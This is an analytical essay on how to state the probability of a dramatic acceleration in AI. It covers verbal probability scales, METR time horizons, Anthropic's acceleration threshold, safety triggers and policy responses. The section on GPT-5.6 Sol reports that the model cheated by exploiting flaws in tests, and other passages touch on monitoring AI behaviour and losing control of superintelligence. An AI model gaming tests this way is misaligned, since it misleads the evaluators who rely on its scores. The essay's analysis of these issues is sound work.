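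Experts who use a term every day can also disagree about what it means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecasters may choose such low numbers because even a 10% chance is high for an avalanche. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophes may likewise call a 10% chance "high", and a listener may think they mean more than 50%.

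Phrases that people take to mean the same probability can also lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which one group gave "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" the same probability. In a separate group, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain".

### Three official scales

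ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, gives a percentage range for each of seven phrases. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and the IPCC each use their own seven-step scale. The table shows which term each scale uses for the same probability. The IPCC's ranges overlap, since anything below 10% is also below 33%, so the table gives the most specific IPCC term that applies.

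| Probability | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 1% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | About as likely as not |
| 60% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
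| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |

Readers who move between the three scales can easily misread a term. An 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. The British scale also leaves gaps between its steps, so a 22% chance falls between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

None of the scales suits extreme jumps in AI very well. Forecasters may disagree about whether the chance is 0.1% or 5%, a fiftyfold difference, but both are a "remote chance" on the British scale. A company that would buy a safeguard once the chance reached 2% couldn't tell from that phrase whether to buy it. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no phrase for 0.1%.

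The British guidance favours words because a figure such as 55% can look more precise than the evidence allows. That is a fair concern when analysts have little data, but a forecaster can give a range, which at least shows how imprecise the estimate is.

### Likelihood and confidence

Equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence, as with the insurer's 1% and the forecaster's 1%. Intelligence agencies describe this difference with a second rating, called confidence, based on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a probability.

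Suppose two forecasters both put the yearly chance of a jump at 1%, but one reasons as if from a record of one jump in 100 trials and the other as if from ten jumps in 1,000. If a jump then happens, the first forecaster's estimate rises to about 2% (2/101) and the second's to 1.1% (11/1,001). Before the jump, a company with a 2% threshold for acting would make the same decision on either forecast, but it would have more reason to keep watching the evidence if it relied on the first, because a single jump could raise that estimate to about 2%.

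ODNI doesn't allow analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the combination can be ambiguous. "We have low confidence that a jump is unlikely" could mean that a jump is unlikely but the evidence is limited, or that a jump is more likely than people think. Using two sentences removes the ambiguity: "A jump next year is unlikely (about 25%). Our confidence in this estimate is low because it depends on one company's data."

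The UK government asks analysts to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. It also asks them to explain briefly what causes the remaining doubt and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

The IPCC also rates confidence but, as *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* notes, generally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. If AI forecasters followed that rule, they would publish almost no probabilities for extreme jumps, and decision-makers would have to supply their own. The intelligence agencies' practice is more useful here, because they give a probability even when their confidence in it is low and say that it is low.

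Ratings of probability and confidence are partly linked, because weak evidence rarely justifies an extreme probability. An analyst who calls an invasion "almost certain" with low confidence has probably chosen the wrong probability. American agencies have disagreed for years about what confidence levels should measure.

In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser proposed splitting confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. In their experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals judged a risky decision. This split is useful for describing METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace. Outsiders can't fully judge how reliable the evidence is because Anthropic redacted much of it, but METR can still tell them how far its staff disagree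 and what would change the staff's minds.

### Do ranges and admitted doubt cost trust?

Experts often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on this, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read facts and figures on subjects such as migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the information was. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, rather than from numerical ranges.

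These experiments were about facts that someone could in principle check, such as how many people had moved to a country. Trust might fall further when a forecaster gives a range of 0.1% to 20% for an event that has never happened. Still, the results don't support replacing a range with a vague phrase, because vague phrases reduced trust more than ranges did.

Ranges that come from disagreement between advisers can cause a different problem. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, intelligence officers gave President Obama estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, ranging from 95% down to about 40% or lower. Obama concluded that the odds were about even. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that disagreement alone is no reason to move to 50%. They say a decision-maker should combine the estimates into one probability and use the spread to judge whether to wait for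 more information.

Numerical probabilities also affect the decisions of the people who read them. In experiments that Friedman and Zeckhauser published with Jennifer Lerner in 2017, national security professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather information first. That goes against the common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. However, when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters.

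### One in fifteen million

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of a small probability. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, the median answer was about 5%. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in odds of "1 in" some number. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of about 750,000.

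The examples may have caused part of this difference, so the result doesn't show what the odds format would do alone. But the format probably matters too, because someone who thinks in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%, so "very small" tends to become 1% or more. With odds, 1 in 1,000 is as easy to write as 1 in 100.

Odds make it easy to add zeros without thinking about what they mean, so the lower answer isn't necessarily better. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 15 million. But the experiment does show that many people who say 5% have not distinguished it from much smaller chances. Surveys about extreme jumps in AI should report how they asked the question, and could ask for both a percentage and odds. If a respondent says 1% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in the other, neither answer deserves much weight until the respondent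 explains the difference.

### A title that became a forecast

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) as the date its authors expected. Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. His median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

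The same confusion led newspapers to exaggerate the delay when the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several articles compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years. Counting from 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*, would have added another year.

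Some articles also presented the default forecast on the group's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's assumptions. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of about three and a half years. It would look like a delay of seven and a half years if counted from the middle of 2027. The AI Futures Project accepts that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

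A chart can prevent this confusion or add to it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 18% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. A bar chart has its tallest bar at 2027, which is what people will remember, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 82% chance that the event won't happen that year. Someone who has to be ready by a particular date will get more use from a line showing the chance that the event has happened by each date. That line reaches 18% at the end of 2027 and 52% at the end of 2030.

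### Three time horizons for one model

A single point on a chart can also hide a choice the analysts had to make. In June 2026 METR gave three 50% time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. METR got 11 hours by counting those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours by counting them as successes.

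The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, so a chart using the 11-hour figure would suggest that progress had stalled, while one using the 270-hour figure would show a large jump. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two of the three figures are far above that.

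METR's three figures measure different things, so it would be a mistake to report them as "between 11 and 270 hours", as if the truth probably lay somewhere in the middle. An employer who wants honest work might care most about the lowest, while someone assessing what a model could do if it ignored the rules might learn more from the others. METR was right to publish all three, but anyone who charts only one should state how cheating was counted.

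Kent faced a similar problem with tables of speculative figures about another country's nuclear weapons. His office worried that someone might separate the tables from the written warnings, so it printed a caution in red across the tables. A chart of time horizons could carry a similar warning, with everything above 16 hours shaded and labelled unreliable.

### Warnings that state no probability

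The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, treats a wide range of futures as plausible, from a plateau in AI capabilities to rapid acceleration. Readers can agree with this whether they give rapid acceleration a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Broad wording helps experts who disagree settle on a text, as Budescu and colleagues point out about the IPCC's verbal terms. But experts writing such a report could also publish their individual probabilities, which would show readers how much they disagree.

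"We cannot rule out a jump" conveys even less, because it is true of any event with a chance above zero. It can still be useful as a trigger for action. If a company's rules require extra safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks some dangerous skill, the safeguards apply whenever it cannot rule that skill out. To be useful as a forecast, the statement must include how low the chance would have to be for the company to rule a jump out. If that threshold is 1%, the company is saying that the chance is at least 1%, but with a threshold of one in a million it is saying very little.

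METR's statement that it would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times has a similar weakness. Kent listed "I'd drop dead of surprise if" among phrases that turn out to mean almost nothing. METR gave a range for the speed-up, but a reader can't tell whether that range should contain the true value 80% or 95% of the time.

Some public warnings include a probability. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate specifies an event, a period and a number, but "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%. "Could" also leaves it unclear whether he meant the chance that AI will kill everyone or the chance that it will become able to. Kent noticed a milder version of this problem in "we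 believe it is likely". Each half of the phrase meant about 75% on his table, so a literal reader might multiply them and get 56%.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI, told CBS News that the chance of losing control of superintelligence in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if companies raced to build it without restraint. He stated the condition on his estimate, which many people forget to do. The AI Futures Project also states a condition for the dates in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)*, which is that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

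The conditions attached to a forecast can change its probability considerably. If a panel thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and its median date assuming it does is 2050, then its overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, not 50%.

Other people can sometimes make a vague prediction specific enough to check. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without defining it precisely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise definition and gives the prediction about a 6% chance under it. But Anthropic might not accept that definition, so it is better for forecasters to write their own.

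### One warning, rewritten

Take a warning of a familiar kind: "We cannot rule out a dramatic acceleration in AI in the near future." The table turns it into a complete statement. **The example is invented, including its probabilities, and is not a forecast.**

| Part | Invented statement |
|---|---|
| Event | The highest ECI score of any publicly available model rises by at least 28 points, twice the recent yearly gain |
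| Dates | From 31 December 2026 to 31 December 2027, with both scores from the edition of the index in use on 31 January 2028 |
| Probability | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| Range | 3% to 25%, the estimates that informed people could reasonably defend on the same evidence |
| Condition | No leading developer stops training new models for more than three months; without this condition, the probability is 8% |
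| Confidence | Low, because few models are available for comparison and much of the best evidence is private |
| Main evidence | For: METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. Against: the ECI frontier kept close to its earlier pace until September 2026 |
| What would change it | A gain of at least 14 points by 30 June 2027 would raise the probability to 34%, and a smaller gain would lower it to 4% |

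The forecaster sees a 20% chance of a long stop in training, and gives a doubling a 10% chance without a stop and a 1% chance with one. The overall chance of a doubling is therefore 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%, or about 8%. A company deciding whether to buy a safeguard should use the 8%, because it doesn't know whether training will stop. A government deciding whether to order a stop needs to compare the 10% with the 1%.

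Readers can also use the last row to check whether the forecast is consistent. If the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of gaining 14 points by June, assuming no long stop in training, the weighted average of the two later probabilities should equal today's probability: 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%. If it didn't, the forecaster would need to revise the estimate now.

A 10% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale and "highly unlikely" on the British one. A company that reads either phrase might do nothing, although 8% is four times the 2% threshold at which its safeguard pays for itself. Kent similarly worried that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would make it sound easier to dismiss than he intended.

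Most people will see only one line of the statement, as happened with the title of *AI 2027*, so the forecaster should write that line too. It could read, "There is about a 1 in 10 chance that AI progress will be twice as fast in 2027, if no leading developer stops training for long."

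## How can decision-makers act on such forecasts?

Companies and governments can't wait until forecasters agree on how likely a jump is, because some precautions take longer to prepare than a jump might take to happen. They can act on a best-guess probability, choose a plan that does tolerably well whichever forecaster is right, or commit in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. Each approach has a serious weakness, so it makes sense to combine them. In late 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of the triggers it had set in advance, and it later slowed some of its work. There is much less evidence that forecasts of a jump changed what governments did.

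### A best guess or a robust plan

The calculation behind the 2% threshold for buying a safeguard also works with several plans and several possible futures. For each plan, a decision-maker multiplies the cost in each future by that future's probability and adds the results. Suppose a government is deciding how much capacity to build for testing AI systems. The invented figures below give the total cost of each plan in millions of dollars, including any damage that AI does.

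| Plan | Pace stays the same | Pace doubles | Progress becomes explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 500 |
| Hire a small team that can expand quickly | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Build a full programme now | 50 | 50 | 60 |

If the government gives a doubled pace a 9% chance and explosive progress a 1% chance, waiting has an expected cost of $10.4 million, slightly less than the small team's $11.7 million. If it gives explosive progress a 2% chance instead, the expected cost of waiting rises to $15.4 million and the team's to $12.5 million. The best plan therefore depends on whether the chance of explosive progress is 1% or 2%, and no forecaster's track record can show which estimate is right.

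The consequences of preparing early, or of failing to, are also hard to estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April report from the research organisation RAND, sets out arguments for and against early preparation. Being unprepared could do severe and obvious harm, while early preparation would leave a country with useful expertise even if advanced AI took until 2050. But badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. These harms are easy to overlook. The report also warns that people can use the threat of a catastrophe to defend almost any amount of spending.

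Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed for problems like this, starts with plans instead of probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change it to deal with those failures and test it again. They often compare plans by their regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs. In the table, waiting has a regret of up to $440 million, the full programme up to $50 million and the small team up to $30 million.

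Analysts can then bring the probabilities back in and check how far they would have to change before another plan became better. If the chance of a doubled pace stays at 9%, the small team has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of explosive progress is between about 1.3% and 56%. Two forecasters who put the chance of explosive progress at 2% and 50% could therefore support the same plan.

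The result depends on which futures the analysts include and how well they understand them. If explosive progress happened too fast for the team to expand, the team's cost in that column might be $400 million instead of $90 million. Its regret would then be $340 million, and the full programme would be the robust choice. Anyone who wants a particular answer can also add an extreme future that favours it, so people still have to judge which futures are plausible.

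### What RAND recommends

Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and scenarios. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts, as the most robust signals. They rate the regularities that link computing power to model performance as medium, and predictions of specific dates as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate its predictions are.

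The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later and then earlier again within a few months.

The event a forecast describes can matter more than the method used to make it. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. A ministry planning for unemployment and one planning for cyberattacks should use different dates.

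RAND's main advice is to treat forecasts of advanced AI as defence planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for such a war because it is plausible and would be very serious, even if they think it unlikely. The timing of preparations should depend on what they are for:

- **Security:** Governments should respond when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, before its release, and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.
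- **Research and infrastructure:** Funding should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- **Jobs:** Governments can wait for signs such as job losses before they expand support, but they need to set up the programmes in advance because legislation takes years.

Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines prove correct.

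They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance cannot tell whether a policy would change that chance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), similarly rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of ending in disaster, since the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Forecasts can also affect progress directly. Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chipmakers worked to meet.

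The RAND report recommends reassessing plans when concrete signs appear, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves or automating more than half of AI research. But it advises against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed many remarkable milestones without a dramatic change in policy, people disagree about what each one means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

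If a company promises only to reassess when a model crosses a threshold, it can always decide that the crossing doesn't matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. As a compromise, a crossing could automatically trigger a temporary precaution, such as a one-month pause on expanding the model's use, while people decide what to do next.

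### How a jump can outrun a trigger

A company sets a trigger by choosing what to measure, how often to test, the level at which it will act and what it will do. It can do this without knowing the probability of a jump, but it needs enough warning to respond.

Suppose a company believes that models become dangerous at 180 points on the ECI. It promises to add safeguards when a model reaches 175, which leaves a margin of five points. It tests its best model every three months. If its models improve by 15 points a year, they gain 3.75 points between tests. At worst, one test gives 174.9, just below the trigger, and the next gives about 178.7, which leaves just over one point of the margin.

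If the pace doubles, the models gain 7.5 points between tests, so the five-point margin is no longer enough. Models that scored 174.9 on one test would score 182.4 on the next. They would have reached the danger level about two months after the first test and a month before the second.

Safeguards also take time to install, so the margin has to cover that period as well:

margin needed = pace × (time between tests + time needed to respond)

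The table assumes quarterly tests and a response that takes two months.

| Pace (ECI points a year) | Gain between tests | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 15 | 25 |

If the company takes two months to respond, five points would be too few even at the old pace. The company should also allow for errors in the scores, which can be off by about three points either way.

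If the pace doubled, testing every six and a half weeks would bring the gain between tests back down to 3.75 points. But the company would first have to notice the doubling, and analysts can need six months of data to distinguish it from a single step. The company would run two quarterly tests in that time. It would therefore be safer choosing a margin and testing schedule that would still work if the pace doubled.

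More frequent tests give little protection against one large jump. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous ECI record by 6.6 points, more than the entire margin in this example. To catch a jump like that, a company has to test each new model before anyone, including its own staff, uses it.

Triggers also stop working when the tests become too easy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. A trigger needs a measure that becomes more reliable near the level where the company must act, but Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

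### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has a trigger for the kind of jump that worries forecasters most. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it either by having a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by making as much progress in one year as would take two at the baseline pace.

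For the second route, Anthropic compares its pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. Under the policy, Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast alone can set off the trigger.

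In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In a May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. It criticised the size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

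METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of information that appeared later, including its own tests of the model. The quality of a company's evidence matters even when its conclusion is right, because the same weak survey could have missed a real acceleration.

By August the answer was much less clear. METR thought Anthropic's July models could plausibly have crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic then changed its public position within about two weeks, in documents for its stock-market listing and in the system card for a new model.

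| Date | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

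The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. But others thought Anthropic's past progress showed that it had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (6 November 2026) that METR's report appeared to show this. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence.

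The disagreement is partly about small differences in a very uncertain number. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and the true figure could easily be above or below two. The policy doesn't require AI to explain the whole doubling, so the existence of other causes doesn't settle whether Anthropic had passed two. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the published evidence can't show that it had.

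Allowing an expected doubling to count is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, but it requires outsiders to trust the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop any work. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. Its separate recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, but it does not commit to following them unilaterally. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

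### Acting before there is proof

OpenAI acted on a possibility instead of an expected trend. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety rules. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. About three and a half weeks later, on 1 September, it classified Astra as critical. One case doesn't show how often such precautions will prove necessary, but waiting for a firm conclusion here would have left the model under weaker controls.

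The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety chapter to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This could give regulators time to prepare before a trigger is reached. However, companies define the risk tiers themselves, so two companies' dates may refer to very different dangers.

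### Forecasts that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic redacted material from METR's November report, including forecasts of how future models would score. Infobae notes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The same problem arose earlier with Anthropic's February case, which, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out, relied substantially on private test results, internal monitoring and the staff survey.

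Even a figure that a company publishes can be hard to interpret. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research thought a much smaller gain would be enough. The table compares the estimates, including one that Redwood Research took from the AI Futures Project's model.

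| Estimate | Productivity gain needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |

Redwood Research's figure is based on the assumption that two-thirds of progress comes from better methods and one-third from using more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. The post assumes that the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so improving methods that quickly takes 5.3 times the labour (5.3^0.55 ≈ 2.5). Its author also considers powers from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the labour required ranges from about 21 times at 0.3 to less than 4 times at 0.7.

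In October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain. Under any of the first three estimates, that gain would mean progress had already doubled, but under Anthropic's April estimate a doubling would still be far away. Staff may also have meant something different by "productivity" than the people who built these models. An official who sees only the headline number cannot resolve this.

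Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI companies monitor how much of their research AI has automated, using a standard format that they could share if necessary. They expect companies to be reluctant to go first, because of competition and the risk of attracting regulation. They also want permanent funding for evaluators outside the companies.

Companies could make their forecasts easier to check without publishing sensitive details straight away. For example, Anthropic could give METR a sealed forecast of its models' scores and let METR publish it a year later, when it would be less useful to competitors. That would be too late to help with decisions made in the meantime, but outsiders could see how accurate the forecast had been and use that to judge the company's next one.

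### What officials and companies did

Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race between the United States and China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian. This suggests that the scenario had reached the White House, but not that it changed any policy.

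Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an order President Trump signed in June 2026. The order created a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models and giving the government early access to those with strong cyber capabilities. One policy specialist called its 30-day review period a reasonable compromise, but asked how much the government would learn about models that companies use only internally. Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. If capability rises by 30 ECI points a year, it rises by 2.5 points in a month, which is half the safety margin in the earlier example.

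US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill that would require regular independent audits of the leading AI developers. The auditors would assess whether each company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it followed its own rules. The bill would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. Both measures are robust in RAND's sense, because they would be useful whether or not a jump came soon. But the bill would block some state laws for three years. House Democrats signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, so Transformer described the bill as unlikely to pass.

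After Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but The Indian Express reports that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

The revised forecasts reached the defence press quickly. On 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on the news site Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Some military planners probably heard the forecasts through such coverage, but it is not evidence that they changed their plans.

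Anthropic provides the clearest case of a changed decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

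Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and the company had acted proactively. He also said AI might soon be able to build its successors without human help, and that waiting periods could keep the process from accelerating out of control. Expectations about future progress therefore seem to have influenced the decision. METR's findings can't have been the only reason, since Amodei had called for a slowdown two months before they came out.

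The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. Suppose a company produces a new model every two months and can't begin work on the next one until it can use the last. A 14-day wait would make each cycle about 23% longer, while a 60-day wait would roughly double it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.
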